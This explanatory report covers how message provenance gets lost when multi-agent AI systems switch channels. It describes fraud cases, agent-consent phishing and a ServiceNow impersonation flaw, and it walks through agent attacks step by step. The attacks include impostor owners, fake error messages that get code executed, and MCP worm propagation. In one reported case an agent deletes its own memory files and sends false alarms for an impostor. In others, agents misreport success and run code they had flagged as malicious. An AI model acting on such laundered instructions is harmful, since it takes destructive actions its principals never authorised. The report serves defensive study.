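# Message Provenance When Multi-Agent AI Systems Switch Channels

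## What a channel switch is and how a message loses its origin

Message provenance is the record of where a message came from, who altered it on the way and on whose authority the sender acted. Offices rely on such records, most of them informal, such as a letterhead or a familiar voice on the phone. Software now needs them too, because companies have begun to give routine work to AI agents that pass messages to one another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A message between agents may start as an email, become a line in a chat room and end as an instruction to a bank. These changes usually remove the evidence of who wrote the message, though they often leave its wording largely intact.

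A channel is any path by which a message reaches a person or an agent, such as an email thread, a chat room, a tool response or a network connection. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' communication by whether the other end is a user, another agent, or the environment of tools and data. A channel switch happens when a conversation or a piece of content moves from one channel to another. Forwarding an email to a chat room is an obvious example. A less obvious one is an agent reading a web page and writing what it learned into a memory file, which a different agent opens a week later.

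Many channels also host sessions, each a series of messages that the parties treat as one conversation with shared state. The parties don't have to prove who they are with every message, because they assume that whoever passed the check at the start is still the one talking.

### Four questions about one message

Someone who receives the message "please pay this invoice to our new account" can ask four things about it:

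- Who sent this?
- Is it unaltered?
- Is it true?
- Was the sender entitled to ask?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A real employee of the supplier can send an unaltered message with a mistyped account number, so the sender is genuine but the content is false. A junior clerk can report the new account accurately and still have no right to change it. Computer security has long had separate words for two of the questions, but neither word covers whether a message is true. Reiter, in *Understanding Authentication and Access Control in Distributed Systems*, defines authentication as determining who made a request, and authorisation as determining whether the requester is trusted to have what they requested.

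*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, sets separate design goals for origin, evidence, authority and freshness. The freshness goal is to stop anyone from replaying an old genuine message as a new one. Ghosh separates these goals because the usual tools all identify the sender, and the sender can't be assumed trustworthy when an attacker may have hijacked it.

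A computer has no direct contact with a user such as Alice; it only receives bytes over a connection. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) therefore treats a communication channel as a principal, a party that can make requests in its own right, and asks when one principal "speaks for" another. If there are good grounds to hold that a connection speaks for Alice, a server can treat what arrives on it as hers. Those grounds apply only to that connection, so they do not justify attributing the same words to Alice when they arrive on a different connection an hour later.

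### What an agent reads

A language model's context window is the text it reads at one time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this text as a single stream of tokens (fragments of words) that contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Markers called role tags divide the stream, and each role is meant to carry a different amount of authority. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, not as commands. If an agent fetches an inbox with a tool, however, one "tool" tag can cover every email in it, so the tag doesn't distinguish the finance director's emails from a stranger's. The distinction matters because, as Ye and colleagues note, a fund transfer request from a manager is routine, while the same request from a stranger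 may be catastrophic.

This weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in material an agent reads so that the agent acts on that text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in the text of a CV. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf.

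### What MCP and A2A carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a host application that runs a client, which sends requests to servers that offer tools. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool call carries the tool's name, its arguments, the protocol version and a name that the client gives itself, such as "my-app". That version also removed protocol-level sessions, in which a server issued a session ID that the client had to repeat on every later call. According to the project's post on the release candidate, a server that needs to remember something now issues an explicit handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Requests can also carry trace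 identifiers, which help engineers match up logs from several systems. The server cannot tell from any of these fields whose words the arguments came from.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol by which agents find each other, exchange messages and manage tasks. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how an agent delegates work to another agent whose internal workings it cannot see. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists four objects in the protocol. An agent card is a public file that describes an agent's abilities, its address and how to log in to it. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state. A message has a role, some identifiers and content, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. According to A2A's documentation for enterprises, payloads carry no user or client identity. The client instead puts its credential in an HTTP header, where the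 server checks it. A program that saves the message but discards the header therefore loses the evidence of who made the request.

### What signatures and secure connections prove

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text and that it is unchanged. The signature can travel with the text, so the check works as well in a chat room as in the email where the text began. However, the signature covers the text's exact bytes, so even one extra space invalidates it. Developers who sign A2A agent cards therefore first convert the card to a standard form with fixed spacing and field order. The signature remains valid when the text is copied exactly, but not when it is summarised. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the key holder deserves trust. Ghumare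 warns that a signature on an agent card establishes the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that secures "https" connections. When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two ends then encrypt their messages in a way that exposes tampering. TLS ordinarily identifies only the server. The client identifies itself another way, often with a bearer token, which is a credential that works for whoever holds it. In a stricter variant, mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate. TLS protects messages only while they travel between the two machines. Once the text arrives, the receiver can store it or send it on, and a third party can't tell from the copy which connection it came through.

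### One invoice across four hops

Suppose a company owes a supplier £48,000, and an email arrives in the supplier's name with new bank details for the invoice. A mail agent posts a summary of the email to a shared chat channel. A planning agent reads the post and sends an A2A request to a payments agent, which calls a bank tool through MCP. The email is an ordinary business request with no hidden command or trick aimed at a language model, and each agent does its usual job. The evidence of where the email came from disappears in the same way whether the supplier or a thief wrote it.

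The email arrives with a sender's address, a record of the mail servers that relayed it and, usually, a signature from the sending domain's server. There may also be an earlier thread with the old bank details and a phone number to ring. Much of this is weak evidence, and a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox would pass most of the checks, but it can at least be examined. The mail agent then writes: "Supplier has changed its bank details. £48,000 invoice now payable to the new account." The agent wrote this summary itself, so the domain's signature does not cover it. If the sender's address was one letter off, the reader will not learn of it unless the agent mentioned it.

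A summary can drop a claim's origin even when the model that wrote it can identify that origin correctly. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested research agents on 100 bundles of web pages about invented subjects. Every page in a bundle repeated a claim that went back to one weak source. When asked directly about the origin, GPT-4o, by now an old model, labeled 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's label to the summary cut that number to 3. The experiment used factual claims rather than payment requests, but the information was also lost in the handoff.

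**From summary to chat post.** Before posting, the mail agent still has the email in its context window, next to the summary. After posting, the chat platform accurately shows the mail agent's account as the sender, along with the time of the post. Because the platform checked the account's login, the post's sender is better verified than the email's was, but that sender is the mail agent, not the supplier. A colleague who scrolls past sees a statement from one of the company's own systems, in a room where outsiders cannot write. Unless the post links back to the email, the only trace of the supplier is a mention in the text.

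**From chat post to A2A request.** The planning agent has the post, the account that made it and the name of the room. It writes a new message, such as "Update the supplier's account and pay £48,000." The payments agent receives this with a task ID and, in the HTTP header, the planning agent's credential, which it can verify. The record no longer shows the mail agent's involvement either. In Ghumare's sample code, the requesting side's message has the role "user", which could apply equally to a person's request or an agent's paraphrase of a paraphrase. Without anyone deciding to change it, a report that somebody had asked for something has also become an instruction to do it.

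Rewriting at each step can damage the content too. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims that had no supporting evidence through a chain of five summarising agents that handed over only text. When all five agents used the same model, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 74.73% after the first agent to 62.67% after the fifth. With five different models, it fell from 93.53% to 31.33%. The study used small open models and tested the mixed chain in only one order, so the figures are a poor guide to what a stronger system would do. More relevant here, the prompt told every agent to write a "concise verified summary", though no agent received anything to verify the claim with. A planning agent that reads "verified" in a chat post cannot tell from that word whether anyone checked the claim.

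**From A2A request to bank tool.** The payments agent holds a request from an authenticated colleague and a task ID. It sends the bank's MCP server a tool name, an amount, an account number and its own access credential, which is valid because the company issued it for this purpose. The bank can establish with high confidence that the company's payments agent made the call and that nobody altered it on the way. But it has no way to ask whether the supplier changed its bank details, or whether anyone at the company with the authority to approve that change did so.

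Nobody forged anything after the email, and every login was genuine. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, explains that a run can become unsafe even when each exchange is valid on its own, if translation, summarising, state updates or delegation lose the origin or authority that a later decision needs. An investigator might reconstruct the path afterwards from the logs of the mail system, the chat platform and the agents, but this is hard because existing systems often record sources or tool calls but do little to integrate provenance across agents, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in agents, found. In any case, the payments agent needed to know where the message came from before it paid.

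The error is to treat a check on one channel as if it covered another. The chat platform's check of the mail agent's account is treated as a reason to believe the supplier, and the payments agent's check of the planning agent as a reason to think the company approved the change. Fraudsters have long led people into the same mistake, and agents have already made it outside the laboratory.

Engineers have proposed four defences. Signed messages carry a digital signature, so a later reader can check who wrote them, whatever channel they arrive on. Channel binding ties an authentication to one secure connection, so it fails if someone relays it over another. Strict session rules specify what a session identifier entitles its holder to, which messages are allowed at each step and what state carries over. Information-flow control labels data by origin and uses ordinary code, outside the model,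 to enforce rules about what that data may influence.

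## How fraudsters carry a victim's trust from one channel to another

Criminals exploited this error in people before AI agents existed. A typical fraud starts on a channel that people readily distrust, such as email or text message. The fraudster then moves the conversation to a channel that feels more reliable, such as a video call or an encrypted app, and what the victim sees or hears there settles any doubts about the original message. Most victims in the cases below had checked something, but the check covered less than they thought.

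### The faked meeting at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction, sent in the name of the company's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO). SC Media reported that the employee at first suspected phishing, a message that impersonates a trusted party to get money or login details. The email also invited the employee to a group video conference, and that call changed the employee's mind.

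The video meeting showed fake versions of the CFO and several people from the headquarters' finance department whom the employee recognised, according to The Standard's *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*. The fraudsters had used YouTube video and audio of the real people to make recordings, which never interacted with the victim, police said in HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fake CFO gave instructions and left the meeting on a pretext. The fraudsters then sent more payment instructions by instant message, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. Within about a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

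The fraudsters deceived Arup without breaking into its computers. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

On the video call, the employee checked faces and voices but not who had set up the call. The invitation came in the email that the employee already distrusted, and the faces came from public video, so the real CFO need not have been involved. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the UK head office (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*), and the same check would have exposed it a week earlier.

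Police said in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that the fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible. These messages all came from one group, much as the web pages in Jiao and colleagues' experiment all went back to one weak source, but someone who hears the same thing on several channels may take it for corroboration. Rank also helped the fraudsters. Tyler Chan, a senior police inspector, pointed out that subordinates don't usually interrupt their supervisors, and that a boss who claims to be swamped and leaves at once gives nobody a chance to ask for clarification. The recordings couldn't answer questions, so asking the "CFO" one directly might have ended the fraud.

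In a second case in Hong Kong that May, a fraudster posing as the UK finance chief of a trading company contacted an employee by WhatsApp rather than email. The fraudster then used altered footage in a video conference of nearly half an hour and obtained almost HK$4 million.

### Impostors who ask to change apps

Criminals who impersonate US officials text the target, chat briefly about a subject the target knows well, and almost at once ask to continue on Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates this activity to at least 2023. CyberScoop reported that the impostors justify the move by saying the discussion is too sensitive for text messages. Some send AI-generated voice messages. On the new app, the supposed official may talk about trade policy, propose a meeting with the president or mention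 a seat on a company's board. The requests include a wire transfer abroad, a copy of a passport and an introduction to someone the target knows.

A target can check the name, the photograph, perhaps the voice, and whether the person talks sensibly about the subject, but an impostor can prepare all of this from public material. An encrypted app adds no evidence of identity, though it may feel as if it does. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a conversation but doesn't verify who is at the other end.

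Sometimes fraudsters use the change of platform itself to attack. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were breaking into accounts by sending malicious links that they claimed would move the conversation to another messaging service. An impostor who succeeds can then write to the target's contacts from an account they already trust. According to the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, hackers associated with Russian intelligence gained access to thousands of messaging accounts, mainly by posing as the app's support service and asking for verification codes (*Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, 2026). They did not break the apps' encryption. A friend can therefore correctly confirm that a message came from the usual account on the usual app and still be wrong about who wrote it.

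Fraudsters can also move a victim from voice to video. Hang Seng Bank's *FMLIT Publicity Materials for 4Q 2025* (2025) describes a postgraduate finance student in Hong Kong who took a call about a phone number supposedly registered in the student's name and linked to a fraud. The caller transferred the student to the "Xiamen Municipal Public Security Bureau", where someone posing as an officer gave an ID number and then switched on video to show a police uniform. The student lost over HK$1 million. The ID number and the uniform both came from the person whose identity they were meant to prove. The student had never dialled the police, and the first caller controlled where the transferred call went.

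### Fake help desks and numbers to ring

In a mailbox-flooding attack, the criminal signs the target's address up to many newsletters and services, and the inbox fills with mostly harmless junk. Soon someone phones, or writes on the company's chat system, claiming to be from the IT help desk and offering to fix the problem. Microsoft's security researchers described such attacks in May 2024. The callers persuaded employees to open Quick Assist, a remote-help program that comes with Windows, and enter a code that let the caller see and control the computer. Some of these intrusions ended in ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays.

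The employee can confirm the problem the caller describes by looking at the inbox, but this doesn't show that the caller works for the help desk. The person who caused the flood of messages would know about it before the IT department did, though the employee may naturally assume that only IT could know so soon. The FBI has described another scheme that relies on a real problem, in which someone posing as an FBI agent contacts a fraud victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link for updating the victim's crime report.

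Callback phishing gets the victim to call the fraudster. The fraudster sends an email claiming, for example, that a subscription is about to renew for several hundred dollars, with a number to call to cancel. The email doesn't need a link or an infected attachment, so a mail filter that looks for those has little to detect. The person who answers the call poses as customer service and persuades the victim to install remote-access software or give away login details.

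In callback phishing, victims call a phone number given in a fraudulent email. This looks like good practice because they click on nothing and phone the company before acting. The phone network correctly connects them to the number they dialled, but because that number came from the email, the call can't verify that the company sent it.

### What the loss figures count

Business email compromise is the FBI's name for frauds that use compromised accounts or deception to bring about unauthorised transfers of money. Its victims are businesses or individuals who deal with suppliers or regularly pay by wire. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these totals:

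| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion |

The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more in total.

Despite the category's name, the FBI's definition covers compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications as well as email. The totals do not separate a fraud that used a single email from one that added a phone call or a faked meeting, so they don't show how much of the $3 billion depended on a channel switch. Each complaint also gets only one crime type, so a fake help desk may be counted under tech and customer support fraud ($2.13 billion in 2025), and an impostor of a cabinet secretary under government impersonation, where losses nearly doubled in a year to $798 million. Adding the categories together would not isolate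 the frauds that switched channels, because each category also includes frauds that stayed on one.

The figures for AI have a similar weakness. Business email compromise involving AI caused $30 million in losses in 2025, about 1% of the category, according to *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese. The Arup fraud alone cost nearly as much as that US total. The FBI applies its AI label when a complaint refers to AI, so the figure may leave out victims who took a cloned voice for the real one and never mentioned AI.

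The figure people usually quote for what a second channel adds dates from 2022, when IBM's X-Force security team reported that its simulated targeted phishing campaigns drew a click from 17.8% of recipients on average, and from 53.2% when the campaign added phone calls. This threefold difference is large enough to take seriously, but the campaigns may also have differed in their targets and stories, and someone who clicks a link may not go on to wire money. A better test could isolate the effect of the calls by sending the same email to everyone in a company, phoning a randomly chosen half, and counting how many people in each half completed the harmful action.

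### Trust transfer, and why people rely on it

Commerce researchers use the term "trust transfer" for when people trust an unfamiliar source because it seems connected to one they already trust. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), Katherine Stewart found that online shoppers' trust in an unfamiliar store depended partly on how much they trusted other sites associated with it, how similar the sites seemed, and how much the sites seemed to deal with each other. Evidence that the store also sold through a traditional channel could raise trust in its website.

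This transfer of trust is often reasonable. A trusted site that links to a store has chosen to do so and stands to lose some reputation if the store cheats people. A manager who introduces a new supplier to the accounts department takes a similar risk. In the frauds above, the stranger creates the connection without the trusted party's knowledge. The Arup email named the CFO, but the CFO had never vouched for the sender. The two situations can look nearly identical to the recipient, who sees a familiar name beside an unfamiliar address in both.

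People could hardly work if they had to establish trust again on every channel. A colleague emails to say that the office line is down and gives a mobile number. A customer who has dealt with a firm by letter for ten years gets a call from its new account manager. Most such messages are genuine, so someone who demanded fresh proof of identity each time would spend much of the day on it and annoy many honest people. Even the Arup employee's reasoning had some merit, because until recently a video call with a group of recognisable colleagues was so difficult to fake that it was good evidence they were there. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software and had one in about 45 minutes, though he didn't find it very convincing.

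The case for carrying trust across channels is therefore strongest where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo. Going to the wrong meeting room wastes five minutes. The fraudsters in these cases asked for payments to new accounts, login codes or permission to control a computer, any of which can do great harm before anyone notices. When a familiar person writes from a new number or platform, the FBI advises verifying the new contact details through a platform already confirmed. People can then keep the trust they have built up, but they return to the channel where they built it before extending it to another.

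### Calling back on a number already known

The usual defence against a fraudulent payment request is to phone the supposed sender on a number found independently of the request, such as one in a signed contract or a supplier record that predates it. In the invoice example, someone at the company would call the supplier's accounts office on the number it has used for years and ask about the new bank details. How convincing the email looks then matters much less, because the thief has to control the phone line as well as the mailbox, or persuade whoever answers the call.

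Calling a supplier to check an email protects the customer much less if the phone number comes from that email. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief has a 1 in 50 chance of getting into the supplier's mailbox and a 1 in 200 chance of getting control of its phone line. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if the customer takes the number from the email, a thief who controls the mailbox can supply a number that an accomplice will answer. The thief's chance of getting past both checks is then about 1 in 50, and the call leaves the customer more confident than before.

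A bank did something similar in April 2025, after a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of another victim's complaint a month earlier, and it contacted the sending bank to confirm the wire instructions. The fraudster had no part in that conversation. The instructions turned out to be false, and the sending bank was able to recall the money.

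Calling back to verify a request fails when the phone number came from the fraudster, and callback phishing is the clearest example. A fraudster may also send new contact details weeks before sending new bank details, so that the false number is already in the supplier record when someone looks it up. Companies that rely on calling back therefore need to protect changes of phone number as carefully as changes of bank account.

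Checking a message through a known channel can also fail when the attacker controls that channel. Writing back to a friend's hijacked Signal account reaches the hijacker. A phone number is usually harder to take over, but criminals can persuade a mobile operator to move someone's service to a device they control, a fraud known as SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with $17.4 million in reported losses. If a thief has taken over the mobile number of a supplier's finance manager this way, a customer who dials the correct number will reach the thief.

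Cloned voices matter mainly when people rely on the voice to verify who is speaking. On an incoming call, a voice that sounds like the CFO's is now weak evidence of identity, and Adams and Reese warn that cloning may undermine some voice-based verification procedures. On an outgoing call to a known office line, the evidence comes chiefly from the number, so a clone doesn't help a thief who can't answer that line. A clone becomes useful after a SIM swap, because a customer who dials the correct number reaches the thief and hears the expected voice.

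The Hong Kong police have also advised people to ask a caller to turn their head, and to check the caller's identity through the content of the conversation. A prerecorded meeting like the one in the Arup case would probably have failed both tests. These tests become less useful as live fakes improve, and the FBI already warns that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Calling back doesn't require anyone to judge whether a face or voice is real. The FBI also suggests that families agree on a secret word in advance, which avoids the same problem and works on any channel until an outsider hears it.

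It is also safer for the caller to ask the supplier to read out the account number from its own records than to ask, "Did you email us about the new account?" A clerk may honestly answer yes to that question after sending an email, unaware that a thief then altered the account number in it. Whoever pays also has to know where the request came from, which the payments agent in the invoice example did not.

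### BluePhishing and the genuine approval screen

In November 2026 news outlets reported BluePhishing, a technique that uses a request to approve an AI agent. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint devised it and tried it in an experiment, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, attributed it to criminals. According to Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, and eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also called it a demonstration. ITPro's *Hackers are capitalizing on AI hype to ramp up social engineering attacks* reported that Microsoft had observed criminals using the branding of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to spread malware. BluePhishing differs from this impersonation because the victim approves a real agent template that belongs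 to the attacker.

The technique concerns Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a system that gives AI agents their own accounts in a company's cloud. An agent blueprint is a template that sets the configuration and permissions for a group of agents. Antipov describes the attack in these steps:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own cloud organisation and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen.
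2. The victim approves. An administrator can approve permissions for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can only delegate access that they already have.
3. Entra adds an object representing the attacker's blueprint to the victim's organisation and automatically gives it the right to create agent accounts.
4. The attacker looks up the organisation's identifier and an employee to name as the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. Neither requires a break-in.
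5. Using the blueprint's own secret, the attacker creates an agent inside the victim's organisation and obtains an access token for it.

One approval can lead to as many as 250 agent accounts, and the attacker never needs the victim's password. A careful victim might check the web address and correctly conclude that the consent screen belongs to Microsoft, but the address does not show who wrote the blueprint or whether that party deserves access. Device-code phishing, in which the victim enters an attacker's login code on a genuine sign-in page, exploits the same kind of check.

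The victim may also consent to more than they realise, because new agents can inherit permissions that the blueprint's owner requested in advance. In Proofpoint's tests, the inherited user permissions did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to query Microsoft's cloud. Administrators can control the original consent but cannot separately revoke the blueprint's right to create agents. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) traces many of these opportunities for attackers to Entra's older system for approving applications, which the agent system closely follows.

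A company that thoroughly vets an honest vendor before approving its blueprint can still be exposed if someone later breaks into the vendor's systems. An attacker who manages to add a credential to the blueprint can reach every agent identity based on it, in any organisation, according to Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Proofpoint recommends restricting consent to outside blueprints, examining the permissions they request, and watching Entra's logs for newly created agents.

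## How AI agents make the same mistake

In BluePhishing, a person approves an attacker's agent after checking only that the approval screen is genuine. AI agents and the ordinary programs around them can make the same kind of error with no person involved. They may wrongly accept as evidence a display name, an email address that links two accounts, or a comment posted from a trusted account.

### A false owner in a new private channel

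*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, email, files and scheduled tasks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a server on the chat platform Discord. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. A researcher called Chris owned one of the agents, Ash.

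In the eighth case study, a researcher who did not own Ash kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, noticed the discrepancy and refused again.

Still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the conversation. When asked, it began preparing a system shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The researcher also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access to it.

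Ash could not see the old channel's history from the new one, so it had lost its earlier refusals and its reasons for suspicion. But OpenClaw loads a set of files into the model's context window on every turn, whatever the channel, and these include a profile of the agent's user. Ash therefore still had its reason to obey Chris, without the history that had made it doubt the sender was Chris.

Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, next to the display name, so that the agent could compare IDs in any Discord channel, including a new one. They call this a partial fix, because a Discord ID doesn't help when a message arrives by email, and an agent that works across many platforms may not have a stable ID to check on each. The fix also relies on the model to compare the IDs every time. Ash had already shown that it could compare IDs,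 but it still accepted the impostor in the private channel without further checks.

The researchers later used the same trick to spread a false story. One of them posed as Chris, told Ash that an invented person was threatening violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants in the study were asking about the urgent message. The email did come from Ash's account, so a recipient who checked the sender would not have discovered the impostor on Discord.

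Programmers can build the same mistake into ordinary code. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that some of the connectors linking OpenClaw to chat platforms used changeable names to decide whether a sender was on an allowlist, the list of people whose messages the agent accepts. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, any user who changed their display name to "alice" could pass as Alice. The developers fixed this by removing the name comparison, so that the connector checked only the permanent ID. The language model had no part in the decision, so a better model would not have prevented the mistake.

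An agent that looks up another by name can also reach the wrong one, because the name on an A2A agent card doesn't have to be unique. When two agents share a name, the program that looks up agents should stop with an error. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a program that continues instead can send the task to the wrong agent every time. One proposal to A2A's developers would give each agent a persistent identifier as well as a name.

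### ServiceNow's linked accounts

ServiceNow makes software that employees use to order equipment, report IT problems and look up internal information. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from other platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so it has to match each sender to a ServiceNow account. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could exploit this matching to act as any user whose email address they knew. The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

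The outsider gained access through a chain of four steps:

1. An outside program identified itself to ServiceNow with a fixed secret. For the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents, this secret was the same for every customer.
2. The program supplied the email address of the person it was supposedly acting for. ServiceNow linked the conversation to the account with that address and didn't ask for a second proof, such as a code from an authenticator app.
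3. ServiceNow then handled everything in the conversation with that account's permissions.
4. The conversation could start an AI agent. The company did not need to have made the agent available on any chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the user had permission to run it.

The secret was meant to identify the connecting program, but anyone who learned it could use it against any customer with these connections switched on. The email address identified the account to open, and outsiders could often guess it. Neither was evidence that the account's owner was taking part. Even if a company required a password and a second factor on its ordinary login page, the attacker could bypass that page.

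Before AI agents were involved, an outsider could do little with the weakness. The outsider could send a message to the company's IT staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address that the outsider didn't control. However, ServiceNow also gave its customers an example agent that could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello got this agent to create a new account and give it full administrative rights. Costello then took over the account through the normal "forgot password" process.

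The agent was set to ask for confirmation before each change. Its questions also went to the other address, so Costello could not see them, but he waited about ten seconds and sent an approval. The confirmation step was supposed to put a human in control, but the agent accepted approval from the same unverified party that had made the request, much as a victim of callback phishing calls the number in the fraudulent email.

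AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts for customers and supplied patches to customers who run the software themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow also replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026. AppOmni warns that customers could recreate the weakness in their own connections, and recommends requiring a second factor when accounts are linked. It also advises companies to review new agents before use and switch off those that nobody needs.

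Costello demonstrated the whole attack, from an email address to an administrator's account, but ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, according to CyberScoop. A CISA assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, also lists no exploitation.

### Requests that pass through a trusted agent

In the attacks below, an attacker's words reach one agent, which passes them to a second. The second agent acts on them because they came from the first, so the attacker doesn't have to impersonate anyone. Other attacks do rely on impersonation. The attacker may guess a session's ID, insert messages into an open session, or type a false sender line into text that the model will read.

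Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this with models that are now several generations old. They used three open-source frameworks in which an orchestrator typically assigns work to agents that read files, browse the web and run code. A user asks to see what is in a file. The attacker has written a fake error message in the file, claiming that it will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this "error" to the orchestrator. The orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file, and the attacker gains control of the computer.

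The attack exploits the orchestrator's reliance on error messages from its own agents to decide what to do next. The orchestrator might treat the text of a stranger's file with some caution, but the fake error makes that text look like a report from one of those agents on the state of the task. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's request.

When the attack arrived through a web page, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Earlier kinds of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1%. When a user directly asked for the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the request was disguised as an error report, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials. The requests differed in wording as well as route, so the route may not explain the whole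 gap, but a model's refusal of a direct request was a poor predictor of what the system would do.

Warnings also got lost between agents. In several runs, the agent that handled the code recognised it as malicious and wrote warnings next to it. The agent then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the agent to run the code. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, summaries similarly lost the origin of a claim.

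*Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, studies agents that share workplace systems such as Slack, GitHub, Jira, email and Notion. One agent reads an MCP tool description that an attacker has tampered with and writes some of the attacker's text into a shared channel. Later, another agent reads the channel as part of its normal work. That agent may have different permissions, so the attacker can reach tools the first agent never had.

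Using a test program called MCParasite, Yildirim and Kultekin got the attack to work from end to end in 21 of 26 channel tests. They counted a test as a success only if the second agent made an unintended tool call, because an agent that reads hostile text and ignores it has done nothing wrong. The attack worked at least once through every kind of shared channel they tried, though the results varied with the model and the rest of its context.

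The tests establish that the attack doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one chat program. The 21 successes, a rate of about four in five, can't be used to estimate the share of companies that are vulnerable, because Yildirim and Kultekin chose the models, channels and permissions and ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do no damage. The poster lists several ways to break the attack chain, including separate contexts for separate tasks, provenance tracking and human approval for sensitive actions.

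A similar weakness turned up in a real project in 2026. Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, in a public repository on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two kinds of agent used in the repository. A triage agent read code changes proposed by anyone and could label and comment on them. More powerful agents worked only for trusted people, who started them by posting a comment that began with a particular name.

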